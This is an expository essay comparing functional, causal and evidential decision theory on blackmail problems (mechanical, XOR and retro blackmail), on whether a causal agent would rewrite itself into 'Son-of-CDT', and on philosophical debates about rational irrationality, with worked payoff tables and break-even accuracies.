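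What counts as "before" can matter for a similar reason. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) distinguishes an ex ante value that lets everything correlated with the policy vary from one that counts only what the policy causes. If the predictor reads the agent's genes, a CDT agent choosing its policy the day before the prediction will still choose to two-box, because its choice can't change its genes. The causal calculation would give one-boxing the $990,000 only from a standpoint before the agent's birth, with its genes still open to choice.

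## Payoffs under blackmail

A policy of refusing blackmail makes it likely that the blackmailer will leave the agent alone, much as a policy of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem makes it likely that the predictor will fill the box. But refusing requires a far more accurate predictor than one-boxing does to be the better policy. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, can do $1,000,000 of damage and threatens only people she expects to pay. Refusing then has a higher ex ante expected value than paying only if she predicts correctly more than 99.9% of the time. At 99% accuracy, both FDT and CDT agents pay.

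### Mechanical blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who obtains the source code of a wealthy AI system that trades on the stock market. The researcher has written a virus that stays dormant for a day after its release and then crashes the market, unless the system pays $100 million to stop it. A crash would cost both the researcher and the system at least $150 million. The researcher can use the code to predict the system's behavior perfectly, and releases the virus only when quite sure that the system will pay.

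Yudkowsky and Soares turned this into the "mechanical blackmail" problem. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so her threat is credible. She is a perfect predictor, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving her letter.

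Let D be the demand and L the loss from refusing it. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter and loses D, which is $1,000 here, while an agent whose policy is to refuse gets no letter and loses nothing. With the original sums, the payer loses $100 million and the refuser still loses nothing.

A CDT agent that has received the letter can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, so it pays, and so does an EDT agent. The blackmailer writes to them because she can foresee that they will pay. Either agent would gladly have paid beforehand to bind itself to refuse. An FDT agent compares two outputs of its decision procedure for the input "I have received the letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer almost certainly runs the program and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she almost certainly does not run it, so no letter is sent and the agent loses nothing. The FDT agent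 therefore refuses.

FDT reaches this answer the same way it does with transparent boxes, and a version of CDT that chose its policy in advance would again agree. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent who chooses policies can always match one who reacts to each observation separately, because reacting that way is itself an available policy. That is true of the ex ante score, but it leaves open whether an agent who already has the letter should care about that score.

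The situation in this last question cannot arise if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, because anyone who receives the letter and refuses has proved the prediction wrong.

### Mistakes about refusers

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who always threatens agents who would pay, but also, with probability 0.0009, mistakenly threatens one who would refuse. A policy of paying therefore always costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. An FDT agent refuses, even after it has been threatened and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it.

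If e is the probability that the blackmailer threatens a refuser, refusing costs eL on average and paying costs D. Refusing is better when e is below D/L, which is 0.1% here. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent would pay if the chance of error were "0.011%", but this must be a slip for 0.11%. Refusing would cost $1,100 on average at 0.11%, so the agent would pay, but only $110 at 0.011%, which would give the agent even more reason to refuse than before.

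Refusing does much better in the original virus case because the demand is two-thirds of the damage. It is better than paying even if the researcher mistakenly releases the virus against six in ten refusers.

The refuser's $100 advantage in the $900 example is the difference between two much larger amounts. In 99.91% of cases the refuser escapes the demand and is $1,000 better off than a payer, which is worth $999.10 on average. In the other 0.09% it is $999,000 worse off, which costs $899.10 on average. An agent who has received the letter knows it is in the second group, where paying is better by $999,000 however rarely the blackmailer makes mistakes.

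### Mistakes in both directions

A fallible blackmailer will also overlook some payers. If her accuracy is p for both kinds of agent, she threatens payers with probability p and refusers with probability 1 − p. The average losses are

Paying: pD

Refusing: (1 − p)L

Refusing is better when

p > L/(L + D)

which for mechanical blackmail is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 0.999001.

| Accuracy p | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing |
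|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500 | $500,000 |
| 0.9 | $900 | $100,000 |
| 0.99 | $990 | $10,000 |
| 0.999001 | $999 | $999 |
| 0.9999 | $999.90 | $100 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 |

At 99% accuracy, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use for Newcomb's problem, refusing loses about ten times as much as paying, so an agent following FDT's formula pays. Such an agent refuses only when the blackmailer is very accurate or the demand is large compared with the damage, so the popular summary that FDT agents do not give in to blackmail is not true in general.

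| Demand | Loss from refusing | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $150 million | 0.6 |
| $1 | $9 | 0.9 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.999001 |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

The break-even accuracy in Newcomb's problem is only 0.5005, although the sums of money are the same as in the blackmail problem. A one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, whereas a refuser accepts a small risk of losing $1,000,000 to save at most $1,000, since payers never lose more than the blackmailer demands.

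For the same reason, FDT gains little over CDT in this problem. Above the break-even accuracy, the FDT agent's advantage is p(L + D) − L, which rises to $1,000 when the prediction is perfect. Below it, the advantage is zero because both agents pay. In Newcomb's problem, the advantage at 99% accuracy was $979,000.

The FDT agent also has to know how accurate the blackmailer is, and overestimating her accuracy is the more expensive mistake. If the agent refuses because it thinks she is 99.95% accurate when she is really 99% accurate, it loses $9,010 more on average than if it had paid. If it pays when it should have refused, it loses at most $1,000 more. Such high accuracy would be hard to verify, because by a standard statistical rule of thumb, the agent would need to observe about 3,000 refusers, none of them blackmailed, before it could be 95% confident that her error rate for refusers was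 below 0.1%.

### Donald, Stormy and the one-dollar demand

In Schwarz's version, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is considering blackmailing him. If she does, Donald can pay her or expose her as a blackmailer. Exposing her would also reveal his indiscretion and hurt them both, so he would rather pay. Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. If she knew that Donald would expose her however much it hurt him, she would not blackmail him. According to Schwarz, decision theorists usually take such cases to show that an agent can be better off being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude instead that exposing her is rational.

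Suppose paying costs Donald 1 and exposing Stormy costs him 9. Being disposed to pay and being disposed to expose her then have equal expected losses if Stormy judges people correctly 90% of the time. If she is right 95% of the time, a Donald who would pay loses 0.95 on average and one who would expose her loses 0.45. If she is right only 80% of the time, the average losses are 0.8 and 1.8, so FDT recommends paying, as CDT does.

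Schwarz then considers a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep secret something the victim has done that would ruin them if it came out. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because a person who refuses would probably not have faced the demand. Schwarz cannot see how this is relevant to someone who does face it, since they can no longer escape the blackmailer's attention.

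He adds two stipulations to block easy replies. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent could find itself in this position. The victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing cannot deter future blackmailers.

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, paying leaves this victim $999,999 better off than refusing. But a demand of only $1 also raises the accuracy the blackmailer needs for an FDT agent to refuse. With errors in both directions, the agent refuses only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. It pays the dollar if the blackmailer is right 99.9% of the time, which most people would call extremely reliable. Schwarz's example is therefore a counterexample to FDT only if "extremely reliable" means far more accurate than 99.9%.

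Suppose it does, and the blackmailer always threatens payers but threatens only one refuser in ten million. Ten million payers lose $10,000,000 in total. Ten million refusers lose $1,000,000, all of it borne by one person, who is ruined. The reply to Schwarz is that refusing is the better policy even though it ruins one person. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a blog post by a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, describes the disagreement as one over whether to judge the policy, as defenders do, or the one branch in which it goes wrong, as critics do. The post expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle which side is right.

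A commenter on *Quantum suicide, decision theory, and the multiverse* argues that an agent cannot get both advantages by adopting a policy of refusing and then paying if blackmailed anyway, because an agent who would break the commitment when the time came has not made one. In the formulas, such an agent is a payer, and an accurate blackmailer will treat it as one. The argument is correct about how agents with different policies fare, but it does not show that a person who has received the letter has a reason to refuse, since the blackmailer's decision is already in the past.

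Some defenders of FDT try to supply such a reason. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent in a sense acts as if it could not tell whether it was facing a real threat or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. The commenter dxu, quoted by a reader under Schwarz's post, argued similarly that the victim might be the real person or a hypothetical one in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that the decision to pay or refuse determines which. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. If the blackmailer ran a conscious simulation of her victim, the victim might have grounds for doubt. But if she relies on notes about the victim's character, she creates no simulated victim who could wonder whether he is real, and FDT gives the same advice in both cases.

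Schwarz also objects to how FDT evaluates refusal. In nearly all the scenarios that FDT considers under "refuse", no demand arrives, so nobody refuses anything. These scenarios can't tell me what would happen if I refused, because an answer to that question must describe scenarios in which I do refuse. He suggests that FDT's defenders should describe the theory only in terms of what would happen if FDT gave a different output for this problem, not what would happen if the agent acted differently. FDT's formula already works this way, so the objection doesn't change the payoffs. It does remove one source of FDT's appeal, since its defenders can no longer claim that it answers the ordinary question about the consequences of an act.

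Neither side claims to have proved its verdict on the $1 case. Schwarz concedes that he cannot establish his from premises that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept, and says that they cannot establish theirs either. He also agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population.

He prefers to make agents hard to blackmail in another way, by changing what they want. If Donald is so proud that he would rather be ruined together with Stormy than submit to her, he should expose her according to CDT. She can foresee this, so she leaves him alone. If submitting means a loss of 1 and ruin a loss of 9, the harm to his pride from submitting would have to be greater than 8. In mechanical blackmail, the agent's pride would have to be worth more than $999,000.

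A proud Donald faces different payoffs, so his refusal does not show that CDT does well in the original problem. Schwarz's claim is about how to design agents. To build one that would prosper in a world like ours, he would give it CDT and suitable feelings. But pride is less flexible than FDT. An agent that finds submitting worse than losing $999,000 also refuses when the blackmailer is only 99% accurate. It then loses $10,000 on average, while an FDT agent loses $990.

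### XOR blackmail

CDT and FDT do not always disagree about demands from accurate predictors. In XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapted from another case by Soares and Fallenstein, both theories refuse and both do equally well. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

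- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains the whole arrangement. The case is named after "exclusive or", the logical operation that requires exactly one of two statements to be true.

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays. Given the letter, the house has termites if and only if the agent refuses, so paying is much better news. A CDT agent refuses because paying does not get rid of termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because the output of its procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

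Let t be the probability of termites, with L and D again standing for $1,000,000 and $1,000. If the predictor is infallible, a payer receives the letter only when there are no termites. The average losses are

Paying: tL + (1 − t)D

Refusing: tL

Refusing saves an expected (1 − t)D, where t is the probability of termites and D is the $1,000 demanded. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calculates the expected payoff of paying slightly differently. It subtracts the $1,000 even when the house has termites, although an agent who pays would get no letter in that case. This overstates the saving, but refusing still has the higher expected payoff.

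In the original case, an AI investor faces a 0.4% chance of a corporate scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a letter-writer demands $100 million. CDT and FDT agents lose 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average. An EDT agent loses the same amount to scandals on average, plus 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million to the letter-writer.

In XOR blackmail, refusing has a higher expected payoff than paying at every level of predictor accuracy. A less accurate predictor sends some letters to the wrong people, but a payer still loses $1,000 whenever a letter comes, a refuser never pays, and both are equally likely to have termites. CDT recommends refusing because paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, but it recommends paying in mechanical blackmail, where the payment prevents the damage.

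Comparing only people who receive the letter makes paying look better than it is. Payers with a letter lose just $1,000, while refusers with a letter lose $1,000,000, because the letter reaches only payers without termites and refusers with them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even an EDT agent that understands itself perfectly is misled by this comparison and pays, unless it assigns paying a probability of zero.

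CDT and FDT agents would still explain their refusal differently. Suppose each has received the letter, has termites, and is asked what would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent says it would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent says it would still have had the termites but would never have received the letter.

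### Blackmailers who ignore predictions or commit first

The case for refusing in mechanical blackmail depends on the blackmailer treating refusers differently from payers. If she threatens payers with probability h and refusers with probability e, refusing is better when hD is greater than eL, or

h/e > L/D

If paying costs $1,000 and refusing a threat leads to $1,000,000 in damage, a policy of refusing has the higher expected payoff only when the blackmailer is more than 1,000 times as likely to threaten someone who would pay as someone who would refuse.

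A blackmailer who ignores predictions threatens agents who pay and agents who refuse equally often, so h/e is 1 and paying is better whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. An FDT agent pays in that case because its decision procedure doesn't influence whom she threatens. Like a CDT agent, it can only choose between losing D and losing L. An example of such a blackmailer is a malicious program that attacks every computer it can reach.

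A few blackmailers who threaten everybody can make refusing a bad policy, even if all the others are perfect predictors. If an FDT agent will meet one blackmailer and cannot tell which kind she is, it pays when more than one in 1,000 threaten everybody, because refusing then costs more than $1,000 on average. If the agent can tell them apart, it does best to pay those who threaten everybody and refuse those who predict. But then a blackmailer who predicts has a reason to pretend that she threatens everybody.

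Whether a blackmailer acts on predictions depends on what she stands to lose. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes treating such a predictor as another player, who responds to the prediction in whatever way serves her best. In mechanical blackmail, she gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so running the program is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9001% sure of payment. The refuser's break-even accuracy is the same, because it depends on the same two sums.

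The 99% example seems odd because the blackmailer could lose money on average. Suppose half of her possible victims are payers and her predictions are 99% accurate. When she predicts that someone will pay, she is right 99% of the time. Blackmailing that person has an expected gain of 0.99 × $1,000 and an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000, for an average net loss of $9,010. With that accuracy, blackmail is profitable only if payers make up more than about 91% of her possible victims.

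A fixed accuracy does not account for how other potential victims' policies affect whom the blackmailer threatens. A lone refuser among payers has a 1% chance of being threatened, which at these stakes is enough to make paying the better policy. If everyone refused and the blackmailer knew it, she would threaten nobody, and refusers would lose nothing. An FDT agent that shares its decision procedure with most of the other potential victims should take this effect into account, and may refuse at an accuracy where the simple formula favors paying. A CDT agent that has already received the letter still pays.

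A blackmailer who cares about her losses might instead commit to running the program whatever she predicts, so that the victim's policy would not affect her decision. The payoffs for the two sides are then as follows.

| | Victim would pay a committed blackmailer | Victim would refuse a committed blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| She commits | She gains $1,000; victim loses $1,000 | Each loses $1,000,000 |
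| She does not commit | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

Two pairs of plans are stable, meaning neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. In one, the blackmailer commits and the victim pays. In the other, the victim would refuse and the blackmailer does not commit. A CDT agent that learns of the commitment after it is made will pay, so a blackmailer who knows this can safely commit.

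Whether an FDT agent pays a committed blackmailer depends on why she committed. If she would have committed whatever she expected the agent to do, perhaps out of spite, the agent pays, as it would pay a blackmailer who ignores predictions. If she committed because she predicted that the agent would give in to a committed blackmailer, the formula applies to her decision to commit, where h is the probability that she commits against an agent that would pay and e is the probability that she commits against one that would refuse. The agent then refuses if her predictions are accurate enough.

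Blackmail is difficult to analyse when each side can predict the other. The blackmailer wants the victim to treat her commitment as fixed and adapt to it, while the victim wants her to treat the refusal as fixed. Neither the payoffs nor FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, determines which of them adapts. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct diagram of what depends on what, but here the two sides are competing over what that diagram should look like. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* traces the disagreement over refusing blackmail to an old dispute in game theory about whether to honour a commitment once doing so is no longer in one's interest. When both sides have made commitments, the blackmailer faces that question as much as her victim does.

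## What causal decision theory says about replacing itself

A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor can ask whether it should remain a CDT agent. If the predictor has not yet examined the agent, changing its decision theory will change what the predictor finds. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent therefore values becoming a one-boxer at $979,000 before the examination and at minus $1,000 after it. The theory it would choose for itself is thus a mixture of CDT and FDT that depends on when it makes the switch.

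### The value of becoming a one-boxer

Suppose an agent will play Newcomb's problem tomorrow, the predictor will scan it tonight, and the agent can turn itself into a one-boxer this afternoon. At 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers. A CDT agent standing in front of the boxes would ignore this difference, but this afternoon it would take the difference into account, because becoming a one-boxer would cause the predictor to see a one-boxer tonight. The agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change.

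If the predictor scanned the agent yesterday, a decision today to change decision theories does not cause the forecast, so the agent's probability q that box B is full is the same whether or not it changes. The change is therefore worth −$1,000, because its only effect is to give up the $1,000 in box A. This is true even if the predictor could foresee the decision to change.

Switching to one-boxing is worth ΔM − K, where Δ is the increase in the probability of a full box that the switch causes. Δ is 0.98 before the scan and zero after it. An agent that doesn't know whether the predictor has already scanned it should still switch if there is more than a 1 in 980 chance that the scan is yet to come.

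The reversal can make a CDT agent pay twice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online article that defends FDT and its relatives, describes an agent that pays $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it if it takes box A. After the predictor has left, the agent unexpectedly can pay another $100 to send the assistant away. CDT recommends paying, since the agent can then take the extra $1,000 in box A. If the predictor foresaw this, box B is empty and the agent ends up with $800, which is $200 less than if it had never hired the assistant.

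A binding commitment has to withstand the agent's own later attempts to undo it. A CDT agent in front of the boxes would pay up to $1,000 to escape its commitment, so a device it could disable for $500 would not bind it, and an accurate predictor would know this.

### Binding refusals of blackmail

The same method gives the value of a binding commitment to refuse blackmail. The amounts below assume a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000.

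| Situation when the agent can bind itself | Average loss if it would pay | Average loss if it would refuse | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor has yet to look | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Predictor has yet to look, will threaten every payer and 0.09% of refusers | $1,000 | $900 | $100 |
| Predictor has yet to look, is 99% accurate about both | $990 | $10,000 | −$9,010 |
| Letter has arrived | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$999,000 |

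In the first three rows, the value of binding is the difference between the two policies' ex ante scores. While the agent can still influence the prediction, CDT and FDT agree about which policy is best. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, a CDT agent would therefore pay at most $1,000 to bind itself, and nothing if the blackmailer misjudges more than 0.1% of refusers. In the original virus case, where the demand is $100 million, the commitment is worth up to $100 million.

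### One switch and two predictors

The agent's choice is more complicated when some predictions about it have already been made and others are still to come. Suppose it can rewrite its decision theory at noon and will then play two games of Newcomb's problem, each with a different predictor. One predictor scanned it this morning and has already prepared her boxes. The other will scan it tomorrow. Both are 99% accurate, and the morning predictor took into account whatever the agent will do to itself at noon.

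The agent could keep CDT, adopt FDT, or adopt a theory that takes both of the morning predictor's boxes but only one of tomorrow's. Writers on FDT call the third theory *Son-of-CDT*, meaning the successor that a CDT agent would choose.

| Theory from noon on | Morning predictor's game, valued by CDT | Tomorrow's game, valued by CDT | CDT's total at noon | Ex ante total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | qM + $1,000 | $11,000 | qM + $12,000 | $22,000 |
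| FDT | qM | $990,000 | qM + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | qM + $1,000 | $990,000 | qM + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |

Calculated with CDT, Son-of-CDT's expected payoff is $1,000 higher than FDT's, and FDT's is $978,000 higher than unchanged CDT's. Ex ante, however, FDT's expected payoff is $979,000 higher than Son-of-CDT's, because a morning predictor who expects the agent to take both boxes usually leaves one of them empty.

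A CDT agent that understands itself knows at noon that it is about to adopt Son-of-CDT, and that the morning predictor has probably foreseen this. Its q is therefore about 0.01, and it values CDT at $22,000, FDT at $1,000,000 and Son-of-CDT at $1,001,000. The values for CDT and Son-of-CDT match their ex ante totals. The agent's only mistake, if it is one, is to value FDT below its ex ante total of $1,980,000. It believes that the prediction is already settled, so adopting FDT would only mean giving up $1,000.

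By CDT's standards, the agent gains $1,000 by making an exception for the morning predictor. It is still using CDT when it chooses at noon, so it treats her forecast as fixed. One could object that she knew the agent would reform at noon, so it could reform completely and expect to find both boxes full. But that argument assumes her forecast varies with the agent's choice at noon, which is how FDT reasons.

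CDT would recommend plain FDT if the exception cost more than $1,000 to program, if tomorrow's predictor rewarded only agents without the exception, or if the only alternative were to keep using CDT. A CDT agent prefers Son-of-CDT only when it can choose freely among all possible theories.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT at time t recommends becoming an agent that will forever do whatever would have been best according to the causal suppositions available at t. The agent doesn't have to foresee which problems it will face. Arbital describes this successor more loosely, as using FDT-style reasoning about correlations that form after the switch and CDT-style reasoning about older ones. Nobody has proved that every CDT agent would choose this successor, and the claim can't be right without qualification. If a CDT agent expected a predictor to reward agents that always take the alphabetically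 first option, it would have a reason to become one.

The timing of the switch matters because it determines whether the switch can affect the prediction. If tomorrow's predictor works from a backup made this morning, a switch at noon cannot affect what she sees, so Son-of-CDT takes both boxes even though she looks after the switch. In Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor one-boxes if the predictor examines it, but two-boxes if she examines the original CDT agent and works out what successor it would write.

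Any agents that Son-of-CDT builds inherit the original date. Two CDT agents with the same goals that switch an hour apart will therefore follow slightly different theories from then on. A CDT agent also has a reason to hurry, because if a predictor scans it before it switches, the delay costs it $979,000 by its own calculation.

### Copies and stolen source code

Son-of-CDT treats an exact copy of itself differently depending on when the copying happened. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that can rewrite itself before facing its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, CDT recommends becoming an agent that cooperates with its copy, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1.

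Suppose the agent misses this chance, and each of the two copies can rewrite itself later. Each copy now regards the other's choice as independent of its own, so it expects to gain 1 by remaining a defector. Both remain defectors and get 1 each.

Adopting Son-of-CDT at this stage does not help the two agents. They will adopt it for the same reasons and run the same program afterwards, and each may know this about the other. But neither one's switch causes the other's, and their resemblance predates the switch, so each reasons about the other as CDT would and defects. With the stakes of the twin dilemma, they receive $1,000 each. If the copying had happened a minute after the switch, they would have cooperated and received $1,000,000 each.

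The exception can cost far more than $1,000 when the earlier prediction leads to a threat. In "retro blackmail", which Soares and Fallenstein adapted from their virus case, the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If he predicts from the original code that the agent would rewrite itself to refuse blackmail, he will not threaten it.

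A CDT agent reasons that the researcher is studying its original code, and that nothing it does now can change what that code implies. If the code implies that the agent will bind itself, the researcher will not release the virus, and binding brings no benefit. If the code implies that the agent will not bind itself, the researcher will release the virus, and it is better to be free to pay $100 million than to lose $150 million. The agent therefore does not bind itself. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the agent is certain that the researcher will release the virus, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from binding it, because being able to pay the researcher saves it $50 million.

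This is the dominance argument for two-boxing, applied to a choice of disposition. It shows why CDT agents cannot fix the problem by planning ahead. The original code is as old as the agent, so the agent could never have changed it. Soares and Fallenstein use the case to answer the suggestion that designers could give an AI system CDT and let it improve its own decision theory. Such a system would correct its behavior for predictions based on its later states, but anyone with a copy of the original code could still exploit it.

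The size of the danger depends on how often predictors use information that an agent can no longer affect. A trader who judges people by their recent dealings would notice that an agent had reformed. But with a predictor who uses only a person's genes or childhood, Son-of-CDT would behave exactly like CDT.

### Rational irrationality

Causal decision theorists have long known that their theory can recommend its own replacement, and many see no contradiction in this. Gibbard and Harper accepted in 1978 that one-boxers would usually leave with more money, and concluded that a good predictor who rewards irrational choices will make irrational people rich. A rational person who learns of such a predictor before it makes its prediction has good reason to become irrational.

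In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used a story from the economist Thomas Schelling to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him and so has no reason to carry them out. Taking the drug is rational, although what the man does under its influence is not.

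In another of Parfit's examples, one of two people on an island enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. The enslaver forgets this and threatens him again to get a coconut, and both die. Parfit thought that the victim was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it when handing over a coconut would have kept him safe. The example closely resembles Schwarz's blackmailer who demands one dollar.

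The philosopher David Gauthier rejected Parfit's separation of the two questions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that if it is rational to be disposed to keep agreements, it is also rational to keep them even when breaking them would benefit the agent more. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing whole policies partly to his later article *Assure and Threaten* (1994). But in that article Gauthier added a condition that FDT lacks, which is that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so will still leave him better off than if he had never adopted it.

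The hitchhiker passes this test because, after promising and paying, he is $1,000 poorer but alive. Someone who has resolved to refuse blackmail fails it if a blackmailer misjudges him and sends a letter anyway. Carrying out the resolution costs him $1,000,000, whereas without it he would have lost only the $1,000 demanded. Gauthier's later view therefore agrees with FDT about paying the driver and with CDT about paying the blackmailer in this case.

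Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divided the problem into two stages. In the first, before the predictor has gathered the information she will use, a player should commit to one-boxing. In the second, after she has gathered it, the player should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares name Burgess and James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, as accepting that a rational agent's advice to itself can change in this way.

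A later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012), compares the case with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay a person $1,000,000 for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a day, but she need not drink it to get the money. Burgess concludes that one can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. A clear-sighted person can foresee that she will have no reason to drink, so she may be unable to form the intention and needs some way of binding herself.

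Some philosophers have held that a fully rational agent would be able to bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) studied puzzles in which agents who cannot bind themselves make an infinite series of sensible choices that ends in disaster. They argued that such a disaster does not count against a decision rule if the agent would have avoided it by binding itself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, showed that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggested rejecting it. If the defence were sound, it would seem to excuse CDT's low earnings whenever an agent could have avoided them by binding itself before the prediction. It would not obviously excuse them in retro blackmail, where CDT recommends against binding even when the agent can do it.

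Under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for Newcomb-like problems already under way. Son-of-CDT makes this split explicit, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares, Arntzenius (2008) also recognised it.

Wolfgang Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) goes further and argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending that we all bind ourselves to one-boxing now, in case we ever meet a predictor. Schwarz notes that FDT is a short step from there, since an agent could deliberately choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose instead of blindly following a plan.

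Schwarz doubts that people should bind themselves in advance when they don't know which predictors they will meet. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only if it predicts that the person would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, since the demon is not predicting that choice. If the demon is 99% accurate, a person who would one-box in the original problem expects $11,000, and a person who would two-box expects $991,000.

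Committing to one-boxing thus loses $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge and gains $979,000 in Newcomb's problem. According to CDT, an agent that might meet either demon in the future should commit only if it is at least slightly more likely to meet the one from Newcomb's problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think that it is. A commenter on his post replies that people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging how they would behave if trusted, whereas demons who reward untrustworthiness are rare. If that is right, the commitment is a good one, but only because of an empirical fact that could have been otherwise.

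### Must a correct theory endorse its own use?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against CDT on the grounds that it advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible. They expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, so they think CDT cannot be our best theory of choice. They prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory would recommend.

Arbital adds that CDT's advice is inconsistent over time. At 7 a.m. a CDT agent will pay to make itself one-box at 8 a.m., and at 8 a.m. it will pay to be free to two-box. Its goals have not changed, and it may have learned nothing unexpected. Economists usually regard paying to throw a switch and then paying to throw it back as a sign of irrationality.

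A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent pays at 7 a.m. for a better chance of a full box and at 8 a.m. to get $1,000. This explains why the agent changes its mind even though CDT applies one rule throughout. But the agent at 7 a.m. still knows that its later self will try to undo its plan, and it must spend money to prevent this. An FDT agent gets the same $990,000 without spending that money.

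How much this matters depends on the price of commitment. If binding itself costs $100, a CDT agent that anticipates the prediction ends up with $989,900 on average, $100 less than an FDT agent. FDT keeps its large advantage only where the CDT agent had no warning, had no means of binding itself, or faced a predictor that had examined it before it could bind itself.

A theory can endorse itself and still be incorrect. Arbital concedes this with the example of "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which always recommends the option that comes first in the alphabet, and so recommends itself over causal decision theory and logical decision theory. The self-endorsement test can at most rule theories out, and whether it can do that is disputed.

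MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that a decision theory can judge acts and dispositions separately. He proposes applying expected utility to anything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. In the causal version of this view, which he calls global CDT, the right act is the one with the best expected effects, and the right sort of person to be is the sort whose existence has the best expected effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even if the right sort of person cooperates. In that case, a rational disposition leads to an irrational act. MacAskill doesn't think "rational irrationality" describes this well, because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

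He compares this to the distinction in ethics between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A utilitarian believes that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but might produce more of it by following simple rules than by calculating. In chess, whoever delivers checkmate wins, but players do better if they also follow advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. If CDT is a criterion of rightness for acts, it need not recommend deliberating with it.

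MacAskill also points out that no human brain could carry out the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires at every moment, so people do better with rules of thumb. This is a problem for the simplest form of the self-endorsement argument, because a person who tried to apply FDT to every decision would also have reason to stop. Defenders of FDT must limit their test to which choices an agent should want to make, ignoring the effort of thinking. CDT still fails this narrower test, because it recommends changing the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem.

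Global CDT answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't achieve the same payoffs as FDT. It evaluates dispositions by their effects, as ordinary CDT does when applied to the act of switching, so at noon it recommends Son-of-CDT's disposition. MacAskill writes that a cooperative character is beneficial if the dilemma will be repeated, if one's opportunities depend on one's past behavior, or if others can see what sort of person one is. None of these conditions holds for two people who already resemble each other and play once in separate rooms.

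An agent also cannot always satisfy both of global CDT's verdicts. It is right to acquire the disposition to one-box and right to two-box when the time comes, but an agent with that disposition will not two-box. Schwarz accepts this and explains it by distinguishing binding from deciding. An agent that has bound itself is like an automaton when it reaches the boxes. It takes one box because it is carrying out a plan, and it makes no decision that could be irrational. On this view, a rational agent may end up one-boxing but can never rationally *decide* to one-box.

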